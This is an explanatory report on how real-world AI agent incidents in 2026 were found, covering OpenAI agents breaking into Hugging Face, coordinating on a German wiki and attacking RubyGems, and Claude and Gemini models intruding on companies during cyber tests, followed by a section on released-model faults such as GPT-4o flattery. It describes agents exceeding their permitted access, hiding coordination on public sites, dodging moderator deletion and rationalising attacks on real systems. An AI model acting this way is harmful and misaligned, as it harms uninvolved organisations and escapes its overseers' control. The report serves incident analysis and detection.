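On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Hugging Face's statement had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and software that seemed to come from security research. OpenAI was running tests of that kind, and its responders had known since late June that agents in one of them were moving around the internal network. The technical report contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI recognized the description.

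OpenAI's alert came on Sunday, July 19, at 12:03 UTC, when a security tool flagged unusual use of access rights in the research network. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended almost six days earlier. The flagged activity came from other agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, some of them with material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats these attacks as separate from the events that led to the break-in, and at first its responders saw no connection either. Without these attacks, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the break-in much later, or only from Hugging Face.

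About five and a half hours after the alert, responders began to stop the test. On July 20 they examined files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, meaning passwords, keys and similar strings that give access to a system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because of the attack.

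The two matching credentials alone did not prove that the companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI writes only that the match raised the possibility. The agents had started with credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, where an unrelated thief could also have found them. The report does not specify whether the two matching credentials had been exposed this way.

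Hugging Face's investigators had also found two further clues, the hostname (the name that identifies a computer on a network) of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account at Organization 1. An unrelated thief might have picked up the same exposed passwords, but would have had little reason to use the same storage account and even less reason to leave traces of an OpenAI computer.

Each company held only part of this evidence. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the files from the outside account, while Hugging Face had the intrusion logs and knew which credentials it had replaced. The hostname might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without help, but no public information shows when its investigators found the hostname or whether they recognized it. The outside account would have been a poor lead for Hugging Face alone, because it belonged to a user whose credentials had leaked,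 and the police could have spent some time investigating that user.

OpenAI went public on July 21, a day after making the link and five days after Hugging Face's statement. After the July 27 report, noze pointed out that there was still no independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI later had its key findings checked by CrowdStrike, a security company that was working for it on the response.

### Other versions of the story

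Press accounts sometimes give OpenAI more credit than its own technical report does. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, wrote that OpenAI detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company to disclose it, though they added that Hugging Face had already contained the attack. According to the report, OpenAI had detected something else, asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials, and learned of the connection to the attack from Hugging Face's reply.

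Accounts also differ on the dates. Fortune (2026) dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to July 9, the day they broke into an application on another company's cloud platform and used it as a base.

| Question | Other accounts | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agents enter Hugging Face's systems? | July 9 (Fortune) | July 11 |
| When did OpenAI contact Hugging Face as a customer? | July 16 (Willison, from OpenAI's own talk) | July 17 |
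| When did OpenAI see the signs that led to the link? | The weekend of July 18 to 19 (Reuters, cited by Forlini) | July 19 |
| Who detected the attack on Hugging Face? | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had contained it (Kahn and Forlini) | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked its agents to it on July 20 |

Most of these differences are small, but the last one matters for judging whether a developer can be relied on to notice its own accidents. The two companies also give different times for when the agents began running commands on the outside application. Hugging Face reports 04:01 UTC on July 9, and OpenAI reports 08:30.

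It also took a while to establish who owned the computers that the agents had used along the way. OpenAI said that the agents had got into four accounts on four public services, and that it would notify the owners directly. One service was the cloud company Modal, and on July 29 Hugging Face corrected its report to say that the agents had entered a Modal customer's application, not Modal itself. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes a further correction the next day, which said that the application was named CyberGym but that an unknown third party had put it online. None of these sources mentions the account owners noticing anything before the two companies investigated.

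### The visit in May

Hugging Face caught the July attack quickly, but CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from September 16, reports that the agents had hijacked user accounts and tested the site for flaws as early as May. 李's Chinese summary of the story, *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, adds that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found the evidence the week before, almost four months after the probing.

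Wiedermann-Moeller concluded that on May 13 the agents had used two accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers, probably to learn how its network was built. There is no evidence that they got any further. Two outside experts found the attribution to OpenAI convincing, partly because the behavior resembled what the company's agents were already known to do. They could not have made that comparison in May, when no such pattern was public.

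OpenAI's technical report covers May 13 but describes only a search for a missing file with one exposed token. A spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed that day's events and told Hugging Face about them privately. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks, plausibly, that OpenAI might have prevented the July break-in if it had caught this activity at the time.

### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

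OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By the next day, the company had found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into three organizations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

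All three happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Claude therefore mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise, at least at first.

The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

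The most serious incident involved a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from this company, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. A good security team could have found such an intrusion in the company's logs, but it would have looked like an ordinary theft because the logs would not have shown Claude's reasoning. In all four transcripts, that reasoning shows that Claude eventually recognized the system as real and carried on, in two cases by persuading itself that the real company must be part of the exercise.

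In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Thousands of organizations may have had a trace of the accident in their logs, but each would have had only one brief contact among many. Someone who combined the logs could have seen that one source had contacted all the targets, but this would have suggested a large scan, not an accident. Because the model stopped on its own, the victim saw no ransom note, outage or deleted files that would have made it look more closely.

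### The package that lasted an hour

Claude Mythos 5 broke into the third organization, a security company, without having targeted it. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, believing the registry was part of the exercise. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was the security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained some of the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

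The one-hour delay was far shorter than in any of the other break-ins described here. PyPI had the sensor it needed to catch malicious packages, and it worked, but nearly all such packages come from people. A package is about as likely to be removed when a criminal has uploaded it as when a confused model has, so the removal was very weak evidence of an AI accident. PyPI appears to have learned of the AI connection only when Anthropic supplied the details in late July.

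Before publishing the package, the model spent a long time trying to get a phone number, then opened accounts with a free email provider and PyPI. Several companies could therefore each have had a small part of the record. But abandoning one sign-up form and completing another doesn't attract attention, and automatic removal gives nobody a particular reason to ask who was behind the account.

The accident was probably hard to notice at the company that owned the malware scanner, even though that company studies malicious software. A security company expects to find malware in its scanner, so the package it had just installed would have looked like part of its normal work. Anthropic does not say whether this company was one of the two it had reached by July 30.

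Anthropic itself had the transcripts all along. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up from August 31, the company explains that it monitored some high-risk tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Suppose, since the real share is not public, that it had sampled 1% of runs at random. The probability of including at least one of the six runs would have been

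1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

With a 10% sample, the chance of detection would still have been only 47%. So the organization with the complete record also had a good chance of missing the accidents until it had a reason to read everything.

Anthropic's reason for starting its review came from OpenAI, which had reached its conclusion with evidence from Hugging Face. Anthropic rightly points out that it found its incidents through its own review, but that review would have started later, or perhaps not at all, if Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders in July.

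### Google, Meta and the UK's testers

Irregular had also run tests for other developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test Irregular was running. Again, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and internet access was available by mistake. According to Google, the model stopped when it realized that the companies were real.

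Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July, so Google heard about the incidents around two months after they happened. Google contacted the three affected companies but felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). None of the companies is reported to have noticed the break-in before Google contacted them. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular told it, once The Wall Street Journal had the story. Its decision not to disclose them earlier was not obviously dishonest, since it had informed the victims and nobody has described serious damage. But as a result, six organizations (the three companies, Google, Irregular and eventually the newspaper) could have known about an AI accident while other outsiders had no information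 about it.

Meta's case is similar but less well documented. One of its models reached another company's systems because of a setup mistake at an outside testing firm, and the public heard about it from Meta, not from the victim. Sabin groups this incident with the others from Irregular's tests.

A testing company is a promising place to look for accidents, because it has transcripts from several competing developers and can recognize a fault that affects them all. Irregular warned its customers, but it had little to gain from telling the public, because it depends on those customers for business and was partly responsible for the mistakes in these cases.

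On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. This time the internet access was deliberate. The model was running on behalf of the institute, which had the transcripts and could publish without waiting for the developer or a victim. Anthropic described the incident briefly on August 31 and said its own analysis was still under way. But government testers can only report what happens in their own tests, and they could not see the training runs and internal tests at OpenAI where the July accident began.

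### Living downwind

In August the security analyst Rich Mogull (2026) argued in *Downwind of the Labs* that the victims of these incidents are like people who live near a chemical plant. The victims of earlier computer failures, he wrote, such as cloud outages and the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled about 8.5 million computers, were customers who had chosen the service and accepted some risk that it would fail. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests and was "simply downwind". Mogull expects governments to step in, as they did with chemical plants, if developers can't contain their accidents.

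Mogull's argument about who should bear the risk is persuasive, but it overstates one point by describing the victims as having no relationship at all with the company that caused the harm. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and published datasets there, and it first asked about the attack in that role. This relationship made contact easier, though it doesn't amount to consent. It may also have made Hugging Face a more likely target, because agents looking for the answers to AI tests had good reason to search a site where AI companies keep their data.

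The comparison works less well for detection. Wind carries a chemical to whoever is in the way, usually exposing the people nearest the plant most, but agents choose their targets. OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face because of what it stored, and models from two developers targeted companies because of the companies' names. A map would not have shown where to put a detector. The PyPI package was the most like a chemical plume, since it affected whoever installed it, and Claude did not know that the security company existed.

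A plume also reaches many people at about the same time, and they can compare what they smell or measure, as the laboratories that found ruthenium in 2017 did. The victims of an AI agent may each see different actions, and companies rarely share their security logs with strangers. They also have no standard measurement that they all take on the same schedule, as the laboratories do with air filters.

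Mogull advises emergency crews to approach an accident from upwind, which assumes that they know where the plume is coming from. Swedish scientists could trace Stockholm's air back to five possible nuclear plants because its path did not disguise its origin. The agents that entered Hugging Face were harder to trace because they had passed through other people's accounts and computers. An investigator who followed the trail back one step at a time would first have reached a stranger's application on Modal or a leaked account at Organization 1, and both owners could truthfully have said that they knew nothing about the break-in.

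## Traces on public websites found months later

Agents also write to public websites, where anyone can look for their traces without asking a victim, a cloud company or a developer for logs. From May to July 2026, OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on such sites. Some site operators noticed the messages at the time but thought they came from spammers or criminals. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly connected the messages with an AI developer until September.

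### A message board on a German wiki

On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language programming site. The wiki is 25 years old, and in the previous decade people had edited it only 20 times.

The agents had the harmless task of looking up facts on the web to answer a timed series of questions, usually five. In one case an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and very little time for each question after that. OpenAI meant the agents only to read the web, but they posted on the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results. The questions were about things like construction wages and cancer rates in Iowa, although Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents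 discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the task as probably a test of hacking ability.

The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted the four researchers to check whether other agents were active on the internet, and they tried several methods. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report's description of one. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it named was UseModWiki, which is more than 20 years old. DSE wiki appears to run on a version of it.

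Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes instead that the researchers asked Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. Both accounts may be right, since the team tried several methods. In both accounts, the researchers used one AI model to guess where other models would go.

The posts were easy to recognize as unusual because the wiki had previously received only two edits a year. Agents edited it on 26 of the 30 days from May 24 to June 22, and Willison puts the number of edits in the week from June 16 at about 13,000. English Wikipedia gets that many edits in a few hours, so the same messages could easily have gone unnoticed there.

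The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, but a moderator began cleaning up on June 2. The agents were then posting lists of links, as spammers have done on neglected wikis for decades. Such a post is probably much better evidence of ordinary spam than of an AI accident.

The posts became more revealing from June 16, when agents began to address each other directly. On June 19 one of them noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. A spam program would be unlikely to do that, but the moderator was deleting thousands of pages and had little reason to study them.

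The researchers could reconstruct most of the deleted pages from the edit history, because DSE wiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters.

### Whose agents they were

At first, an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's, and pointed out that the researchers had not let the company review their findings before publication (TechCrunch, *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet*, 2026). The attribution therefore rested on four kinds of evidence.

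The most obvious trace was the agents' names. The agents used about 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica, and Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. Names are the easiest evidence to fake, because anyone can type one. They can also be wrong by accident, since models from other developers sometimes call themselves ChatGPT after training on text it wrote. The best argument against a hoax is that the wiki had almost no audience, which a hoaxer would want.

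Most of the agents' IP addresses belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives the report's figure as 98.5%. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies. If the probability of using Azure is 0.9 for OpenAI's agents and 0.25 for other possible operators (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 in favor of OpenAI. Anyone with a payment card can rent a machine on Azure, so a hoaxer could have produced this evidence cheaply. The agents also used addresses from Amazon's cloud, from the smaller provider DigitalOcean, and from Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

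Some requests came from addresses that OpenAI lists as its own. A hoaxer can't make up such an address, because the website would send its reply there and not to the hoaxer. But anyone can get OpenAI's computers to make a request, because ChatGPT may visit a web page when a user asks it a question, as OpenAI explains in its documentation. OpenAI also warns website owners that a listed address identifies its network but not a particular user. The lists also have gaps. In August, msandersfresha, in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported on OpenAI's forum that OpenAI had contacted an app from seven addresses missing from the published list. A request from an unlisted address is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was not involved.

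The fourth clue was the timing of visits to the wiki, which publicly logs its visitors' addresses. Addresses connected with OpenAI first appeared on June 21. The agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2. Thirty-three addresses connected with OpenAI visited on June 26, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI.

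If the first visit was unrelated to the end of the posts and was equally likely to come on any of the 40 days from May 24 to July 2, the chance that it fell on the day the agents stopped or the day before is 2/40, or 5%. If OpenAI's staff had found the board and shut the agents down, the chance might be 80%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

This is the hardest of the four clues to fake, because a hoaxer could not make OpenAI's staff visit on a chosen day. But the log is public, so a very patient hoaxer could have watched it and stopped when the visitors arrived. The activity also resumed in July on a different topic, which fits the researchers' explanation slightly less well, though OpenAI may have stopped one job without fixing the underlying problem.

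OpenAI soon resolved these doubts by confirming that the agents were its own. The researchers had therefore attributed them correctly using only public evidence.

### What OpenAI already knew

Reuters published a story on the same day as the report. In the passages Willison quotes, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation of what its agents had been doing. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident were false. Willison calls this a narrow denial, and it does not address when the company found out.

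"Weeks" is also hard to reconcile with the visits of June 21, eleven weeks before publication. The most likely explanation is that the staff who ran the job knew in June and senior people learned later, as happened with the agents' message board inside OpenAI.

In a statement on X, OpenAI called the wiki an example of misalignment, meaning that a model had not followed human intentions, and compared it to examples it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up. He points out that OpenAI answered a letter from members of Congress on August 31 without mentioning the wiki, although one of their questions covered it.

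On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before September 4, the Commission knew about the accident before the public did.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki in time. She may be right, but the connection would have been indirect, because her own team believes a different group of agents carried out the break-in.

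### RubyGems

RubyGems is the public registry for packages written in the programming language Ruby. On May 12, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced "a major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages and said new sign-ups were on hold. The next day, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described it as an attack on the registry's engineers and other staff. Sign-ups stayed closed for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). RubyGems therefore noticed the packages within about a day, but took them for an ordinary attack.

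On May 13, the security company Socket described part of the activity and named it GemStuffer. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) summarizes its findings. More than 150 packages contained scripts that collected pages from the websites of British local councils and published them as new gems. Corgea, another security company, puts the number at 155 and lists the councils as Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark.

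Socket noticed that this was odd. Hardly anyone had downloaded the packages, the code was repetitive and noisy, and it did not seem designed to infect many programmers. The choice of data was also odd, since anyone can read council papers for free. But Socket had no better explanation, and it did not name the attacker in its description.

Some of the packages' names contained a clue, the letters "oai". OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, concerns a gem called "oaifetchgemugkejy". OSV's *MAL-2026-7568* (2026) concerns "chatoaifetch177855509941". If the first ten digits of that number are a Unix timestamp, they stand for 03:04 UTC on May 12, in the middle of the attack. Both entries date from July 7, and no one is reported to have drawn a conclusion from them. "OAI" is a common abbreviation for OpenAI, but also for the Open Archives Initiative,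 which publishes a standard that libraries use to fetch each other's catalog records. Criminals could also have chosen the letters to make a package look trustworthy.

On September 11, four months after the attack began, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed it to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They examined the packages, which were still public, and talked to RubyGems and to RubyDoc.info, a documentation site the agents had also abused. They had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they write that they "believe" the packages came from agents inside OpenAI.

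Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary with the same title, picks out three pieces of evidence:

- many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or fake email address;
- they fetched the same sort of files as the wiki agents, with similar tricks;
- a language model seemed to have written the code.

The first is easy to fake. The third does little to identify the company responsible, since criminals also use language models to write code. Willison finds the second, the odd interest in council documents, the most convincing, but it is the one nobody could have used in May. It meant little on its own but became strong evidence once OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had spent the same weeks looking up obscure public facts.

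One agent had left a comment in its code calling the program a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark. A security analyst who read that in May would reasonably have concluded that the author was a criminal.

Accounts differ on how many packages were involved. Kitts and colleagues started with the hundreds that appeared on May 11 and found that the agents were still using RubyGems in June. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) counts more than 2,000 in May. Socket's 155 packages probably belong to the same flood, because they also targeted Southwark and some had "rubydoc" in their names. But the overlap does not prove that OpenAI's agents made every one.

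OpenAI's reaction was less clear than in the case of the wiki. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the tasks benign. That sounds like an admission that the agents were OpenAI's, but a day later *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company was still investigating. Even a benign task could have had a harmful result. According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys, which are passwords for software, through a flaw that was unknown at the time. It is unclear whether they succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July without knowing about this attempt, and according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told the registry that its agents were behind the attack.

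### More sites within days

Once the data from the German wiki was public, other people quickly found more traces. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who also found the evidence of the May visit to Hugging Face, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

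Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters story from September 9, compared the findings of six investigators or groups. Most had used one or more of these methods:

1. searching for strings of text that also appeared on the German wiki at about the same time;
2. matching the names that the agents gave themselves;
3. looking for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa;
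4. tracing IP addresses, some of which led to Azure.

An identical string is the strongest of these kinds of evidence if it is long and random enough. The gem "oaifetchgemugkejy", for example, ends in what look like six random letters. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, combinations of six letters, so the same ending on another site would almost certainly not be a coincidence. Shared questions are weaker evidence, because a student in Iowa might ask about cancer there too. All these methods became less reliable when the researchers published the data on September 4, because anyone could then copy the agents' phrases. Only traces with a trustworthy earlier date are good evidence, which is one reason wikis that record the time of each edit were so useful.

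The agents had used some obscure websites. Between May and July, they made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008. They also used the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyist site about text editors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, adds that the agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa task on simple text-sharing sites.

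One trace appeared in the statistics that Vanderbilt University publishes on visits to its web links. They showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The public log also recorded the contents of the requests, which included the agents' queries to an FBI database of crime statistics and someone's access key. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that the agents had collected such keys from places where their owners had left them exposed. The researchers stress that the agents did not break into a private FBI database, since almost anyone can get a key.

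Each investigator counted a different number of sites. DeGraff found at least 10, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on Discord, found at least 14 but had not traced most of them to any company. Von Arx's group added up credible finds from several people and got 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed there were more than 10.

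Some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including the German one, and these could be counted as one site or six. Investigators also had to decide whether two or three odd posts were enough to call a site affected.

Biologists have a way of estimating how many animals they have missed, which is to compare two independent searches of the same area. For websites, the formula would be

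estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B / sites on both lists

The number of sites that appear on both DeGraff's list of 10 and Yoon's list of 18 is not public. If it were 8, the estimated total would be 10 × 18 / 8 ≈ 23; if it were only 5, the estimate would be 36. Both estimates would probably be too low because the searches were not independent. Almost everybody started from the same German wiki, so they would all have missed sites where agents used different names and phrases. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

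OpenAI did not give its own count. It told Reuters that it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". It did not say whether it was contacting the sites' owners. Leitner had not heard from the company, although the German wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after its agents.

### Wikimedia checks its own logs

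The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had an advantage over the volunteers because it could search its own server logs as well as the public pages. On October 5 it reported that it had found activity by OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes and summarizes the findings:

- agents had edited practice pages on Wikimedia's wikis, apparently from May 12;
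- they had tried and failed to exploit Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts;
- they had crawled its sites heavily and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, its database of facts.

Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, emphasizes that the operator discovered all this itself and that OpenAI had not reported it. He also considers the facts less dramatic than the headlines, which seems fair, since ordinary readers do not see the practice pages and the attacks on Etherpad failed.

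Wikimedia had the best records but took longer than anyone else to find the traces on its sites, mainly because they looked like ordinary activity. A few strange edits are not unusual on a page meant for practice edits, and search engines and AI companies crawl Wikipedia all day. The number of Wikidata queries might have stood out, but a badly written research program can send just as many. Wikimedia began looking for agents only after others had found them on the German wiki.

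### What the searchers needed first

The table compares the three best-documented cases.

| Site | First known trace | Reaction at the time | Public link to OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE wiki | May 24 | A moderator deleted the posts as spam | September 4 | 103 days |
| RubyGems | May 11 | The registry and security companies described an unknown attacker | September 11 | 123 days |
| Wikimedia | May 12 | None reported | October 5 | 146 days |

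Most of the evidence was public throughout the summer, but people had not considered that an AI developer's agents might be leaving messages on other people's websites, and they did not know what such messages looked like. The Hugging Face break-in raised the possibility in July, and after the German wiki provided an example in September, finding another site took only hours.

Someone who had seen all the reports in May might have been suspicious much earlier. On May 11 and 12 alone, agents tried to edit a public test wiki, flooded RubyGems and wrote on Wikimedia's practice pages. But wiki moderators have no reason to share reports with the people who run a package registry.

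The known sites could help detect later agents. Willison suggests that so many agents ended up on the same forgotten wiki because training may have taught later agents where earlier ones had left messages. If he is right, their successors may return to the same places, and a volunteer could watch a few dozen old wikis at almost no cost. The agents' brief return to DSE wiki in July fits this idea, though agents that were still running could have known the wiki from their own earlier visits.

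These searches can't show how common such accidents are at other companies. Nearly all of the searches started from the habits of one group of OpenAI's agents, and Wikimedia deliberately concentrated on OpenAI. Another developer's agents might use other sites, write in a different style and never mention their maker's name. Such agents may have used some of the sites that Swarmchasers could not trace.

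Agents can also use a public website without leaving anything that the public can read. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had acted on some websites, but did not name them. Two sources told The New York Times that one was the US State Department's, where the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through an online form. The department did not process them. Volunteers could not have found these applications with a search engine, because the form sends its contents to the department and does not publish them.

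## Changes in the behavior of released models

Millions of people use ChatGPT and Claude, and many complain when the answers get worse. If an accident in training damaged a model that was then released, their complaints could reveal it, as long as the damage affected the kind of answers people normally ask for.

### Faults that users noticed

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users for almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) mentions reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. By April 27, users' feedback had helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. It confirmed the problem publicly on April 29. The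 same day, according to The Decoder (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the old version.

OpenAI published its full explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company's tests had looked good, and a small group of trial users had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update.

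Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but they could not tell why until OpenAI explained it. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so the new tone could have been deliberate.

Anthropic's problems later that year took longer to discover. The first of three bugs began on August 5 and sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second bug, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted answers from three Claude models starting on August 25. The third, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the chips), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

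Users began to report worse answers from Claude in August 2025. A programmer's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), describes "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company confirmed two bugs on September 9 (UTC), had identified the causes by September 12 and published a technical account on September 17. The bugs did not come from training. Each produced different symptoms on different machines, so the users' reports pointed to no single cause. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality when demand is high, which suggests that some customers suspected it did.

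The best-documented case of 2026 did start in training. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch. The increase did not seem alarming, but with GPT-5.4, in early 2026, the company and its users noticed many more mentions of goblins, gremlins and similar creatures.

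OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the rest:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Mentions of creatures then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and probably to later models, because OpenAI reuses some model answers as training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it was already in training when the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

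OpenAI dealt with this partly by adding an instruction about goblins to the system prompt of Codex, its programming agent, where users could read it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that on April 28 the business professor Ethan Mollick guessed from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He was right, but the cause, a faulty reward, became public only because OpenAI published it a day later, more than five months after the first complaints.

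That same spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become forgetful and careless. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, all of them changes to the product:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
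- On March 26 it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16 it told Claude to keep its answers short, which turned out to reduce the quality of its code.

At first the complaints looked like normal variation to Anthropic, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Customers who used the same models through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, were not affected. An outsider who had compared the API's responses with the ones people complained about could have worked out that the models themselves were intact.

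| Fault | Start | First complaints | Developer's full explanation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | May 2 (8 days after the start) | Training |
| Claude's worse answers | August 5, 2025 | August | September 17 (43 days) | Servers and software |
| GPT's goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | April 29, 2026 (over 5 months) | Training |
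| Claude Code's decline | March 4, 2026 | Early March | April 23 (50 days) | Product settings |

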